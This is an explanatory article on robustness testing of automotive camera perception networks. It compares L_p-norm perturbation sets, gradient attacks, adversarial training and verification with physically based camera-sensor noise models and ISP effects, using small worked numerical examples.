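# Choosing perturbation metrics for robustness testing of automotive perception: L_p norms and camera noise models

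## What does a robustness test of camera perception measure?

Robustness testing of automotive perception involves changing the images from a car's cameras and checking whether the neural network that interprets them still gives a correct output. Testers call each such change a perturbation. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from training examples, and a small change to an image can alter its output in ways its developers did not foresee. Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use these networks to find pedestrians, lanes and traffic signs, so carmakers want to know how large a perturbation a network tolerates.

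Testers choose perturbations in two main ways. They may take all images within a fixed distance of the original, usually measured by an L_p norm, which is easy to compute with. Or they may imitate the effects of a camera and its surroundings, for example by adding random sensor noise. The same network can do well under one approach and badly under the other.

### From the scene to the network

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, divides an image's path to the network into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application.

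When a camera films a pedestrian at dusk, light from the pedestrian's coat passes through the lens onto the image sensor, an array of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements do not distinguish colours, so the manufacturer covers them with a mosaic of colour filters. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green filters; some automotive sensors use clear filters in place of certain colours. A readout circuit then converts the analogue signals into numbers, often line by line. Many sensor chips also correct defective pixels, remove some noise or merge several exposures to handle scenes with both glare and deep shadow. The raw image consists of the sensor's readings before they are converted into a viewable picture.

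A cable carries this image to the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware or software that produces the picture the network receives. The ISP fills in the two missing colours at each pixel, a step called demosaicing, and usually reduces the number of bits per pixel. It may also adjust colour and tone, remove more noise, rescale the picture and compress it. Engineers generally tune ISPs for human viewers, according to *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, although safety-critical detection systems now use the same cameras.

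The network's output depends on its task. An object detector draws a box around the pedestrian and names the class, a segmentation network gives every pixel a label such as "road" or "person", and an end-to-end driving network may output a steering value directly. The software also uses each finished picture to set the exposure and gain for later ones.

A tester can insert a perturbation anywhere along this path by spraying water in front of the car, smearing the lens, adding random errors to the raw readings, dropping data on the cable, changing the ISP's settings or altering pixel values in the finished picture. The location matters because every later stage changes the perturbation. Demosaicing, for instance, computes missing colours from neighbouring pixels, so an error in one raw reading spreads to several pixels of the picture, whereas an error added after the ISP stays where it is.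 L_p tests normally perturb the finished picture. Kühr and colleagues found that much security research has concentrated on the network's input or on objects in the scene and overlooked the stages between them.

### Which images, which outputs, how many passes

Calling a network "robust" has a definite meaning only if the tester has specified which perturbed images count, which outputs are acceptable, and whether the network must handle all of those images or only a stated share of randomly drawn ones.

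The rule that says which changed images count is the perturbation model. It can be a set of images, a probability distribution over images, or both. The usual set comes from an L_p norm, a measure of the size of a change that takes in the differences of all pixel values. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard formulas. With δ_i for the change in the i-th of n pixel values, they are:

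- L_1 = |δ_1| + |δ_2| + … + |δ_n|
- L_2 = √(δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_n²)
- L_infinity = the largest of |δ_1|, |δ_2|, …, |δ_n|

A greyscale image has four pixels with the values 120, 64, 200 and 31, on a scale from 0 to 255. A tester changes them to 123, 60, 200 and 31. The differences are +3, −4, 0 and 0, so the change measures 7 in L_1, √(9 + 16) = 5 in L_2, and 4 in L_infinity. If the tester instead brightens all four pixels by 4 grey levels, L_1 rises to 16 and L_2 to 8, while L_infinity remains 4, because it depends only on the largest change to any single value.

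An L_p ball contains all images whose distance from the original, in the chosen norm, is at most a radius called epsilon. Both altered images above lie in the L_infinity ball of radius 4, but only the first lies in the L_2 ball of radius 5. With whole-number pixel values, each pixel in the L_infinity ball of radius 4 can take nine values, which makes 9⁴ = 6,561 images for the four-pixel picture. For a colour picture of one million pixels, the count has about 2.9 million digits. Testers cannot try them all, so they run an optimisation algorithm that looks for an image on which the network errs. Such an image, altered on purpose and often only slightly, is called an adversarial example. If the search finds none, one may still exist, and only formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every image in the ball, can rule that out.

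A robustness test needs to define the acceptable output as carefully as the set of images. Definitions differ even for a network that gives each image a single label. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) counts a perturbed image as passed if the network gives the same answer as for the clean image, whereas the formula in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires the true label. A network that misses a cyclist in the clean image and in every noisy version gets a perfect score under Zhao's formula and zero under the other. The stricter definition is clearly better for driving. Huang and colleagues add the condition that a human must still give the perturbed image its original label. Under this condition, a network isn't penalized for failing to report a stop sign that the perturbation hides completely.

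Numerical outputs need a tolerance. *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) suggests treating an output as unchanged when it moves by less than a set threshold, which for a steering network could be an angle. For boxes, testers commonly require a minimum overlap with the true box. However, averages over many boxes or pixels can mislead. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch point out that standard scores weight all objects equally, although nearby ones usually matter more to the car, and that mistaking a person for road is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. They also describe detections that come and go over a short video in which hardly anything changes, a failure that a test on single images would miss.

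As for how many images must pass, worst-case robustness requires the output to stay correct for every image in a stated set. A single counterexample is enough to fail. Probabilistic robustness requires the output to stay correct with at least a stated probability when the perturbation comes from a distribution. The idea goes back to work by Webb and colleagues in 2018, as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) recounts. For an image x with true label y, a network h and a perturbation δ, the two scores are:

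- worst-case score = 1 if h(x + δ) = y for every δ in the set, and 0 otherwise
- probabilistic score = the probability that h(x + δ) = y when δ comes from the chosen distribution

The simplest way to estimate a probabilistic score is to draw many perturbations and count the passes. If 10,000 independent draws produce no error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error probability is below about 3 in 10,000. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the number of draws and the rarity of errors, not on the number of pixels. Scher and Trügler regard plain sampling as unworkable for inputs with as many dimensions as an image because the draws cannot explore the whole neighbourhood, but estimating a proportion does not require exploring all of it. The main difficulty is that errors may be rare. Zhao lists several methods for estimating the probability of rare errors, including multi-level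 splitting, which breaks the estimate of one very small probability into a series of easier ones.

### A distance is not a probability

People loosely call both L_p norms and camera noise models "metrics", but they are different things. An L_p norm measures the distance between two images, which doesn't show how often a camera produces the second image in place of the first. A noise model assigns probabilities to changed images, and the likely ones are not necessarily the closest to the original.

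Suppose, for the four-pixel image, that network A errs whenever the first pixel rises by 4 grey levels or more, and network B errs only when all four pixels rise by that much. The nearest error is at an L_infinity distance of 4 for both, so both networks pass a worst-case test with epsilon 3 and fail one with epsilon 4. If each pixel instead changes independently by a random whole number from −4 to 4, all equally likely, network A errs in one draw out of 9 and network B in one out of 6,561. The error rate also depends on the noise distribution. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of one grey level, rounded to whole levels, network A's error rate falls to about one in 4,300, although its nearest error is still at a distance of 4.

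Scher and Trügler make this argument geometrically. The chance of an error depends on the total probability beyond the boundary between right and wrong answers, in every direction, so the shortest distance to that boundary does not determine it. They also compared error probability with distance to the boundary on a classifier of iris flowers and a neural network for radar measurements of the ionosphere, using 10,000 random draws around each test point. The two measures ranked some test points differently. Both datasets were small tables of numbers and the noise was assumed to be Gaussian, so the experiment illustrates the principle but does not show how large the effect is in driving.

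If a network passes for every image in a ball, it also passes for any random perturbation that stays inside the ball. Wang and colleagues include that restriction in their definition of probabilistic robustness. Ordinary Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it meets the restriction only if the tester cuts off the extremes. They also propose a measure between the worst-case and probabilistic scores, which is the lowest probabilistic score over a set of candidate distributions. When the set includes every possible distribution in the ball, even one that puts all its probability on a single image, this measure equals worst-case robustness. A probabilistic claim therefore differs from a worst-case claim in that it requires knowing how the disturbance is distributed. Wang and colleagues observe that testers rarely know the true distribution and that the Gaussian and uniform noise in much of the literature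 is only illustrative. Real noise can also depend on the image, for example by being heavier in dark regions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the worst-case and probabilistic robustness of 229 trained networks in *PRBench*. Training on worst-case perturbations usually improved both but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. Methods designed for probabilistic robustness preserved more of that accuracy but produced less worst-case robustness. The two properties are therefore related, but a developer can gain one without much of the other. None of the seven image datasets comes from driving.

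### Attackers, sensors and surroundings

The kind of claim a tester should want depends on what disturbs the image. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, mention stickers on objects and patterns on the camera lens that look harmless to people and can completely change a network's prediction. An attacker chooses such a perturbation deliberately, so it makes little sense to ask how often it would arise by chance, and the worst case is the natural standard.

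Sensor noise arises afresh in every frame from the random arrival of light and from errors in the electronics, not from an attempt to fool the network, and its statistics can be measured. In *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications*, Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto (2020) warn that noise may become the dominant factor in an automotive camera's image in low light. Early researchers disagreed about whether ordinary noise ever produces an adversarial example by chance. Scher and Trügler recall that the first paper on adversarial examples supposed such images to be extremely improbable, while a second disputed this and attributed them to the networks' locally linear behaviour.

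The third cause, the environment, is the most varied. It includes rain, fog, glare, dust and insects on the lens. Huang and colleagues cite an end-to-end driving network that turned left instead of right after researchers added rain to the picture, a change that would not alter a human driver's decision. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* classifies 30 "noise factors" of vehicle cameras, most of them not electronic noise. When two of them, obstruction and windscreen distortion, were applied together, the loss of performance differed from the sum of the separate losses. Single-factor results may therefore be a poor guide to performance with a dirty windscreen on a wet night. To study hardware faults, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, simulated images from failing cameras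 and fed them to six object detectors and to a self-driving program in a simulator.

Weather conditions occur with certain frequencies, as sensor noise does, but the frequencies of weather depend on where and when the car drives. Engineers describe this context in the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated driving function is meant to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. An ODD does not translate directly into pixel values, so a tester who includes "night driving on unlit roads" still has to work out how those conditions affect an image. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of situations in the world from the distribution of the data that a sensor records in them, and consider a detailed specification at pixel level impossible.

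A test result is useful for driving only if the test's perturbations represent those the car will meet. A pass in the L_infinity ball of radius 4 establishes that no change of up to four grey levels per pixel value makes the network fail on that image. Its relevance to the unlit road depends on whether the camera's noise there stays within four levels and, if it does not, whether an engineer can still learn anything from the result about larger changes.

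## Why are L_p norms the usual choice?

Testers use L_p norms mainly because they suit the mathematics and software of neural networks. The L_infinity ball is the most convenient because it is a box, meaning that each pixel value can vary between a lower and an upper limit independently of the others. Attack programs, training methods and proof tools can all handle a box with a few simple operations per pixel and no information about the camera.

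A very small network is enough to follow the calculations. It receives a picture of two pixels with the values x₁ = 120 and x₂ = 64 and computes:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 50) = 6
- h₂ = max(0, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 77) = 15
- score = h₂ − h₁ = 9

A positive score means "pedestrian", which is correct for this picture. The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which many real networks use.

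### The worst change in a box

Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. They use backpropagation to compute how fast the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation can also compute how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. The gradient g is the list of these rates, one for each pixel value.

Let the loss in the example be minus the score. Raising x₁ by one grey level then adds 0.5 to the loss, and raising x₂ by one subtracts 1.5, so g = (0.5, −1.5). For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear:

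- loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_nδ_n

In an L_infinity ball, each δ_i can take any value from −epsilon to epsilon independently of the rest, so the tester can maximise each term separately. The best choice is +epsilon where the slope is positive and −epsilon where it is negative, which adds epsilon × |g_i| to the loss. For the whole image:

- worst change: δ = epsilon × sign(g)
- rise in loss: epsilon × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_n|), which is epsilon times the L_1 norm of g

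With epsilon 4, the worst picture has the values 124 and 60. The loss rises by 4 × 2 = 8 and the score falls from 9 to 1, so the network still gives the right answer by a narrow margin.

Other norms also have simple solutions, although the pixels must share one limit on the change. In an L_2 ball, the worst change is epsilon times g divided by the L_2 norm of g. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes this variant. With radius 4, it would lower the example's score by about 6.3. In an L_1 ball of the same radius, the tester would change only the pixel with the steepest slope and lower the score by 6.

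*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the L_infinity step as the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient per image, whereas earlier attacks had relied on a slow optimisation. In one demonstration, changing each pixel value by about one grey level changed the class that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, assigned to a photograph. Such small changes can matter because their effects add up across pixels. If the slopes have an average magnitude m over n pixel values, the loss rises by epsilon × m × n, so the possible effect grows with image size even though epsilon stays the same.

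Goodfellow and colleagues gave a camera-related reason for choosing L_infinity. Digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel value, so a classifier has no good reason to react to differences too small for the sensor or file format to record. This argument justifies a radius of at most about one grey level. It doesn't justify the 8 grey levels that later became common, or the radius of about 64 that they used for handwritten digits in the same paper. They justified that larger radius on the grounds that those images are essentially black and white.

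The derivation relies on the loss being nearly linear throughout the ball. For some simple classifiers it is exactly linear, so the method finds the true worst case. One such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% before the perturbation and 99% after it. The assumption holds less well in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were significantly less linear in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. The attack often works anyway, but a network that resists it may still fail elsewhere in the ball.

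### Repeated steps and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent addresses this weakness by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. It starts at a random image in the ball. Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then returns to the nearest permitted image if the result is outside the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the method a standard tool.

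In an L_∞ ball, which is a box, the program brings a change back within the limit by clipping each pixel separately. If a pixel started at 120, epsilon is 4 and the latest step has taken it to 125, the program sets it to 124. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, but this only narrows the allowed range for some pixels. In an L_2 ball, the program has to measure the whole change, scale it down and deal with the limits of 0 and 255 separately. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues took steps of equal size in every pixel because this made the step size easier to choose.

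This kind of search could miss the worst image, so Mądry and colleagues tested how likely that was by restarting it 100,000 times around each of several images from two small datasets. The final losses were close together. They concluded that gradient-based attacks would rarely find anything much worse, though they conceded that isolated worse points could exist. They also gave an example of a misleading result from a weak attack. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. With any epsilon above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck.

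The same search can serve as a training method. In adversarial training, the developer looks for a damaging perturbation of each training image and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The goal is to find weights that minimise the average of the worst losses:

- minimise over the weights: average over training images of [ maximum over δ in the ball of loss(x + δ) ]

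Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed digits, which reduced its error rate under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. They explained that random changes tend to cancel out because some pixels raise the loss and others lower it, so most noisy images are hardly more difficult than clean ones.

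Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation radii, networks trained on images from the single-step fast gradient sign method learned to resist those images but remained vulnerable to projected gradient descent. They therefore trained with the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, using seven steps of 2 grey levels and an epsilon of 8. The resulting network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the single-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same type of network reached 95.2% on clean images. The method also takes much more computation, since its seven search steps need seven extra gradient computations for every one that updates the weights. Only experiments with camera noise can show whether the resulting networks also cope better with it.

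### Proving that a box contains no errors

Interval bound propagation is a way to prove robustness rather than search for errors. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight, and it does the reverse for the lower limit. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

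With epsilon 4, the inputs of the small network range from 116 to 124 and from 60 to 68. The calculation proceeds as follows:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ − 50 | 116 − 68 − 50 = −2 | 124 − 60 − 50 = 14 | h₁ from 0 to 14 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 77 | 58 + 30 − 77 = 11 | 62 + 34 − 77 = 19 | h₂ from 11 to 19 |
| h₂ − h₁ | 11 − 14 = −3 | 19 − 0 = 19 | none |

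The lower limit of the score is −3, so the method can't confirm the answer "pedestrian", even though the true minimum is 1. This limit combines the highest h₁, which requires x₁ = 124, with the lowest h₂, which requires x₁ = 116, and no picture has both values. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for such connections, and its limits usually get looser with every layer. With epsilon 2, the score lies between 3 and 15, so the proof succeeds.

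Interval bound propagation takes little more computation than running the network twice. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that its bounds on the network's outputs can be quite loose for ordinary networks. They therefore included the bounds in the training loss, so that the network learned weights that made them tight. This approach outperformed more sophisticated methods on CIFAR-10 and two digit datasets. Interval bound propagation is especially well suited to boxes, such as L_∞ balls. To handle an L_2 ball, it would first have to enclose the ball in a box, and would then be checking many images outside the ball.

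Solver-based verifiers avoid the false combination of x₁ values by treating the network as a system of equations and inequalities. The inequalities x₁ ≥ 116, x₁ ≤ 124, x₂ ≥ 60 and x₂ ≤ 68 define the box in the example. The weighted sums are linear equations, and each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases, one where its input is positive and one where its output is zero. The solver then searches the box for a picture with a score of zero or less. Any such picture is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is correct throughout the box.

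In the small network, h₂ never reaches zero within the box, so only h₁ has two cases. The lowest score is 1 if h₁ is positive and 14 if h₁ is zero, which proves that the network is correct for epsilon 4. An L_2 ball would require a quadratic inequality, which many solvers handle less easily, and an L_1 ball needs auxiliary variables to express the absolute values. Proofs for other kinds of perturbation are possible but need more mathematical work.

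The main obstacle is that the number of cases can double with every undecided ReLU. Huang and colleagues note that checking even simple input-output properties can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance efficiently. In *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) wrote that constraint-based tools of the time could handle only a few hundred internal units. This limit made a simple description of the input set even more attractive.

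### A single number that needs no camera

An L_p test has one main setting, epsilon, and its result can also be a single number. Xu and colleagues measure safety by the radius of the largest ball around an image in which the network makes no error. They estimate this radius by dividing the margin of the correct answer by the fastest rate at which that margin can change. In the small network, the margin is 9 and the fastest rate is 2 per grey level, so the safe radius is 4.5 grey levels. The guarantee depends on finding that rate correctly, which is difficult in a large network.

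An L_p robustness test requires only the network and some labelled images. Researchers don't have to measure a sensor, obtain a supplier's ISP settings or record the same scene under different lighting. Those with different cameras, or with none, can therefore compare their results directly.

Public benchmarks have reinforced the use of L_p norms. *RobustBench* (2020), a ranking of robust image classifiers, has leaderboards for L_infinity and L_2 attacks and another for common corruptions such as noise and blur. Its experiments on whether adversarial examples transfer between networks use an L_infinity radius of 8 grey levels and an L_2 radius of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the L_2 radius allows a change of only about 2.3 grey levels per value, so scores under different norms are not interchangeable.

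VNN-COMP, an annual competition, is the main public comparison of verification tools, which prove properties of neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers use a common file format for the properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the competition's goal as comparing the tools' scalability and speed. A good result is evidence that a verifier is capable, whether or not the input sets resemble camera output.

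### Adoption in automotive research

Automotive researchers adopted the norm but had to adapt the definition of a correct output. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) deals with networks that estimate quantities such as road curvature or the distance to the vehicle ahead directly from an image. It proposes counting an output as correct if it falls within a tolerance around the labelled value. The tolerance could come from a contract between carmaker and supplier or from the uncertainty of the labels. When people marked the lane centre twice in the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, the two marks often differed by 10 pixels.

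Cheng also moved the perturbation from the image to a later layer of the network. Every value in that layer may change by up to a bound called kappa, so the perturbation set is still an L_infinity ball, but over internal features instead of pixels. Interval bound propagation from this layer then gives the possible range of the output, and the training loss penalises any part of that range outside the tolerance. For example, if the output can lie between −2 and 5.5 and the tolerance runs from −1 to 4, the centres of the two parts outside the tolerance are 0.5 and 0.75 beyond its limits, so the loss is 1.25 before squaring.

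Starting at a later layer keeps the limits tighter because they pass through fewer layers. A small change in the features may also correspond to a large change in the pixels, such as a distortion of the whole picture. However, kappa has no direct meaning for a camera, so an engineer who knows the sensor's noise still has to determine how far that noise moves the features.

Cheng tested the method on TuSimple, a public dataset of road images with marked lanes. The networks had to find the centre of the car's own lane at a fixed height in the picture. He trained 20 networks and gave the best six another ten rounds of training with the new loss. He then used the fast gradient sign method to find the smallest epsilon that moved an initially perfect prediction by 80 pixels. Some networks needed a larger epsilon on most images after the extra training, while others barely improved. He compared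 each network only with its own earlier version, so the additional rounds may account for part of the gain. He cautioned that the proof covers only the neighbourhood of the training images, so it can't support a claim about the whole operational design domain.

Segmentation needs another definition of robustness. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) defines a pixel's robustness as the smallest L_infinity perturbation of the image that changes the pixel's predicted class. For a whole image, it uses the largest share of correctly labelled pixels that a single perturbation within a fixed epsilon can change to a wrong label. An attack gives only a lower bound on this share, since a better attack might find more errors.

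Cheng and colleagues then argue that counting wrong pixels is not enough. In their example camera, one pixel covers less than a centimetre at a distance of 50 metres, so an isolated error hardly matters, but a cluster in the car's path could hide an obstacle. Their safety check ignores errors outside a critical region and certain errors at the edges of objects, then looks for square windows with too many wrong pixels. On two street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, it judged the image with 86% correct pixels unsafe and the one with 84% safe. They did not perturb either image, so they defined their robustness measures without testing them. They gave no camera-related reason for choosing L_infinity and said readers could easily substitute L_1 or L_2.

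### The case for L_p tests

The strongest practical argument for L_p tests is that an attacker with access to the image data after the ISP can alter any pixel value, unconstrained by the physics of the lens and sensor. Researchers at TU Braunschweig and Volkswagen identify the exchange of sensor data between vehicles as one possible route for such attacks. In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) used L_infinity perturbations to attack a fast segmentation network on Cityscapes images.

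Computing a new perturbation for every frame would be hard with a camera that delivers 20 frames per second, so they also tried a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. Their method needed the network but no driving images. They measured the damage by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap of the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area and averages over all classes. With an epsilon of 10 grey levels, the pattern reduced this score from 67.3% to 4.6%. Two image filters in front of the network raised it to 46.0%, but the pattern had not been designed to withstand them.

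Another attack with the same epsilon removed pedestrians or cars from the network's output and filled the gaps with plausible surroundings. It lowered the average score only to 57.6%. For a driving system this could be the more dangerous attack, because the output still looks like an ordinary street. The experiments used stored images, so they don't show how easily an attacker could insert such a pattern in a moving car. An attacker who could do that could also replace the whole image, so a small L_infinity ball mainly describes an attacker who wants to escape notice.

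The second argument applies even without an attacker. Because a proof for a box covers every image inside it, it also covers combinations of noise, brightness errors and compression artefacts that no tester has thought of. A camera's random noise may sometimes leave the box, but the proof still limits the risk for the image in question:

- probability of an error ≤ probability that the noise leaves the box

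An engineer with such a proof therefore needs only an upper limit on how often at least one pixel value changes by more than epsilon, rather than a complete noise model. Whether this limit is small enough to be useful depends on the camera and the light.

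## What noise does a car's camera produce, and how is it modelled?

How often a camera's noise exceeds a given L_infinity bound depends mainly on how much light each pixel collects. Noise is typically about 1% of the signal in a pixel that records about 10,000 electrons in daylight, but it can exceed 40% in a pixel that records only 10. Engineers can calculate these figures from a few measured properties of the sensor. The image signal processor (ISP) then alters this noise, along with any other error in the raw image.

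### From photons to numbers

The European Machine Vision Association's *Standard for Characterization of Image Sensors and Cameras* (EMVA 1288, 2021) is based on a model of a single pixel. Photons reach the pixel during the exposure, and a fraction of them, called the quantum efficiency, release electrons in the silicon. The circuit converts the collected charge into a voltage, amplifies it and rounds it to a whole number. The system gain K is the number of digital steps per electron.

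Each stage of image capture adds its own errors. Shot noise comes from the light itself, because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects 100 electrons on average, one exposure may yield 93 and the next 108. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean, or 10 electrons at a mean of 100 and 100 electrons at a mean of 10,000. Better electronics can't remove shot noise, which is the same for every type of camera, but collecting more light reduces it relative to the signal.

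Heat also releases electrons, even in complete darkness. This dark current adds a charge that grows in proportion to the exposure time and fluctuates in the same way as shot noise. A camera can subtract the average dark charge but not its random part. Earlier versions of the EMVA standard assumed that dark current doubles each time the temperature rises by a fixed amount. EMVA dropped this formula in 2021 because many modern sensors no longer follow it, and now asks only for measured values. The formula still gives an idea of the scale. If a sensor produces 100 dark electrons per second at a reference temperature and this rate doubles every 8 °C, a 20-millisecond exposure collects 2 dark electrons at that temperature and 64 when the sensor is 40 °C hotter. Those 64 electrons add random noise of 8 electrons.

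Read noise comes from the circuits that read and amplify the charge. EMVA models all of it as one Gaussian term that does not depend on the signal. Read noise can be very small. *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.83 electrons for the most sensitive readout of a Samsung sensor for cars. Finally, rounding to whole digital steps adds quantisation noise with a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps (a variance of 1/12 of a squared step).

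The pixels also differ from one another. Some give a higher reading in darkness (dark signal non-uniformity) and some respond more strongly to light (photo response non-uniformity). Many engineers call these differences fixed-pattern noise, though EMVA considers the name misleading because the pattern stays the same from frame to frame. Differences in sensitivity matter most in bright areas. At a signal of 10,000 electrons, a pixel that is 1% too sensitive reads 100 electrons too high, which is as large as the shot noise at that level.

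Modern sensors may also have whole rows or columns that read slightly high or low. EMVA therefore divides the fixed variance into row, column and single-pixel parts, and warns that regular patterns disturb many image-processing operations. Applications differ in how many abnormal pixels they can tolerate, so EMVA asks manufacturers to publish histograms and lets users set their own limit for when a pixel counts as defective.

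### The Poisson-Gaussian model

The random errors of a linear sensor fit into one short formula, because the variances of independent errors add up. With σ_d for the dark noise in electrons, the variance of a raw pixel value is:

- variance = K²σ_d² + 1/12 + K × (mean value − mean dark value)

The first two terms are constant and the third is proportional to the signal. *Practical Poissonian-Gaussian Noise Modeling and Fitting for Single-Image Raw-Data* (Foi, Trimeche and colleagues, 2008) describes raw noise the same way, with a Poisson part for photon counting and a Gaussian part for the remaining disturbances.

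*PoGaIN*, by Bähler, El Helou and colleagues, derives the noise variance from the model y = α/a + β, where y is the noisy value, α is a Poisson count with mean ax, x is the noise-free value and β is Gaussian noise with variance b². The constant a is the number of electrons per digital step, or 1/K. Because α is a Poisson count, its variance is also ax. Dividing α by a divides its variance by a², which leaves x/a, and the Gaussian noise adds b². The noisy value y therefore has mean x and variance x/a + b².

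Engineers find the parameters with the photon transfer method. They point the sensor at an evenly lit surface, take two images at the same exposure and subtract one from the other. The fixed pattern is identical in both, so it cancels. Half the variance of the difference is the variance of the random noise in a single image. On a sensor with a million pixels, two images give this variance with a standard error of about 0.14%. They repeat the measurement at many light levels and plot variance against mean value. The slope of the line is K, and its height at zero signal gives the dark noise.

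Suppose the variance is 1.52 in darkness and 161.5 at a signal of 400 digital steps. The slope is 160/400 = 0.4, so each electron adds 0.4 steps and the signal of 400 steps represents 1,000 electrons. Subtracting 1/12 from 1.52 and dividing by 0.4² gives a dark variance of about 9, so the dark noise is about 3 electrons.

The other properties need further images:

| Property | How engineers measure it |
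|---|---|
| Quantum efficiency | Compare the number of electrons with the number of photons from a calibrated lamp |
| Dark current | Lengthen the exposure in darkness and record how the mean or the variance rises |
| Effect of temperature | Repeat the dark-current measurement at several temperatures |
| Fixed differences between pixels | Average many dark images and many evenly lit ones, so that random noise fades |
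| Row and column patterns | Average the rows and columns of those images and compare the averages |

A tester without a calibrated lamp can obtain the whole photon transfer curve from one raw image. Koren (2026) uses an image of a test chart with, for instance, 36 patches of different brightness. This works because the noise in each patch depends on the patch's mean digital value and not on its colour. Foi and colleagues' method works on an ordinary raw image, without a chart. It finds areas that appear to have a single brightness, estimates the mean and standard deviation in each, and fits the curve to them. Tampere University offers software that does this automatically.

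Both shortcuts need suitable image areas, and every method has to account for clipping. A sensor can't report a value below its lowest digital step or above its highest. In very dark areas, clipping removes some negative errors, which raises the mean and makes the noise look smaller than it is. Foi and colleagues include clipping in their model.

The formula applies only to unprocessed data from a sensor with a linear response. EMVA also requires the random noise to be independent from pixel to pixel and from frame to frame. If a camera doesn't meet these conditions, EMVA regards the calculated parameters as meaningless. Jähne notes in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* that the simple linear model no longer suffices for a growing number of cameras. EMVA now publishes a second document for cameras that are not linear or do not provide raw data. The methods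 in that document do not use the photon transfer curve.

### What the ISP changes

EMVA names demosaicing, denoising and edge sharpening as typical steps that violate the independence condition. Simple versions of the first two show why.

In a Bayer mosaic, each pixel without a green reading has four green neighbours. The simplest demosaicing method gives that pixel their average. If the neighbours have independent noise with a standard deviation of 6 steps, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 3 steps and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour. The green channel therefore alternates between measured values and less noisy calculated ones. Real ISPs use more elaborate methods that follow edges, so the noise pattern also depends on the image.

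Denoising spreads the errors further. A filter that replaces every value with the average of a 3 × 3 block reduces independent noise of 6 steps to 2. Two horizontal neighbours then share six of their nine input values, so their errors have a correlation of two thirds. The remaining noise looks like soft blotches several pixels wide instead of fine grain. A tester who adds independent noise of 2 steps to the finished picture would match the strength of this noise but not the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

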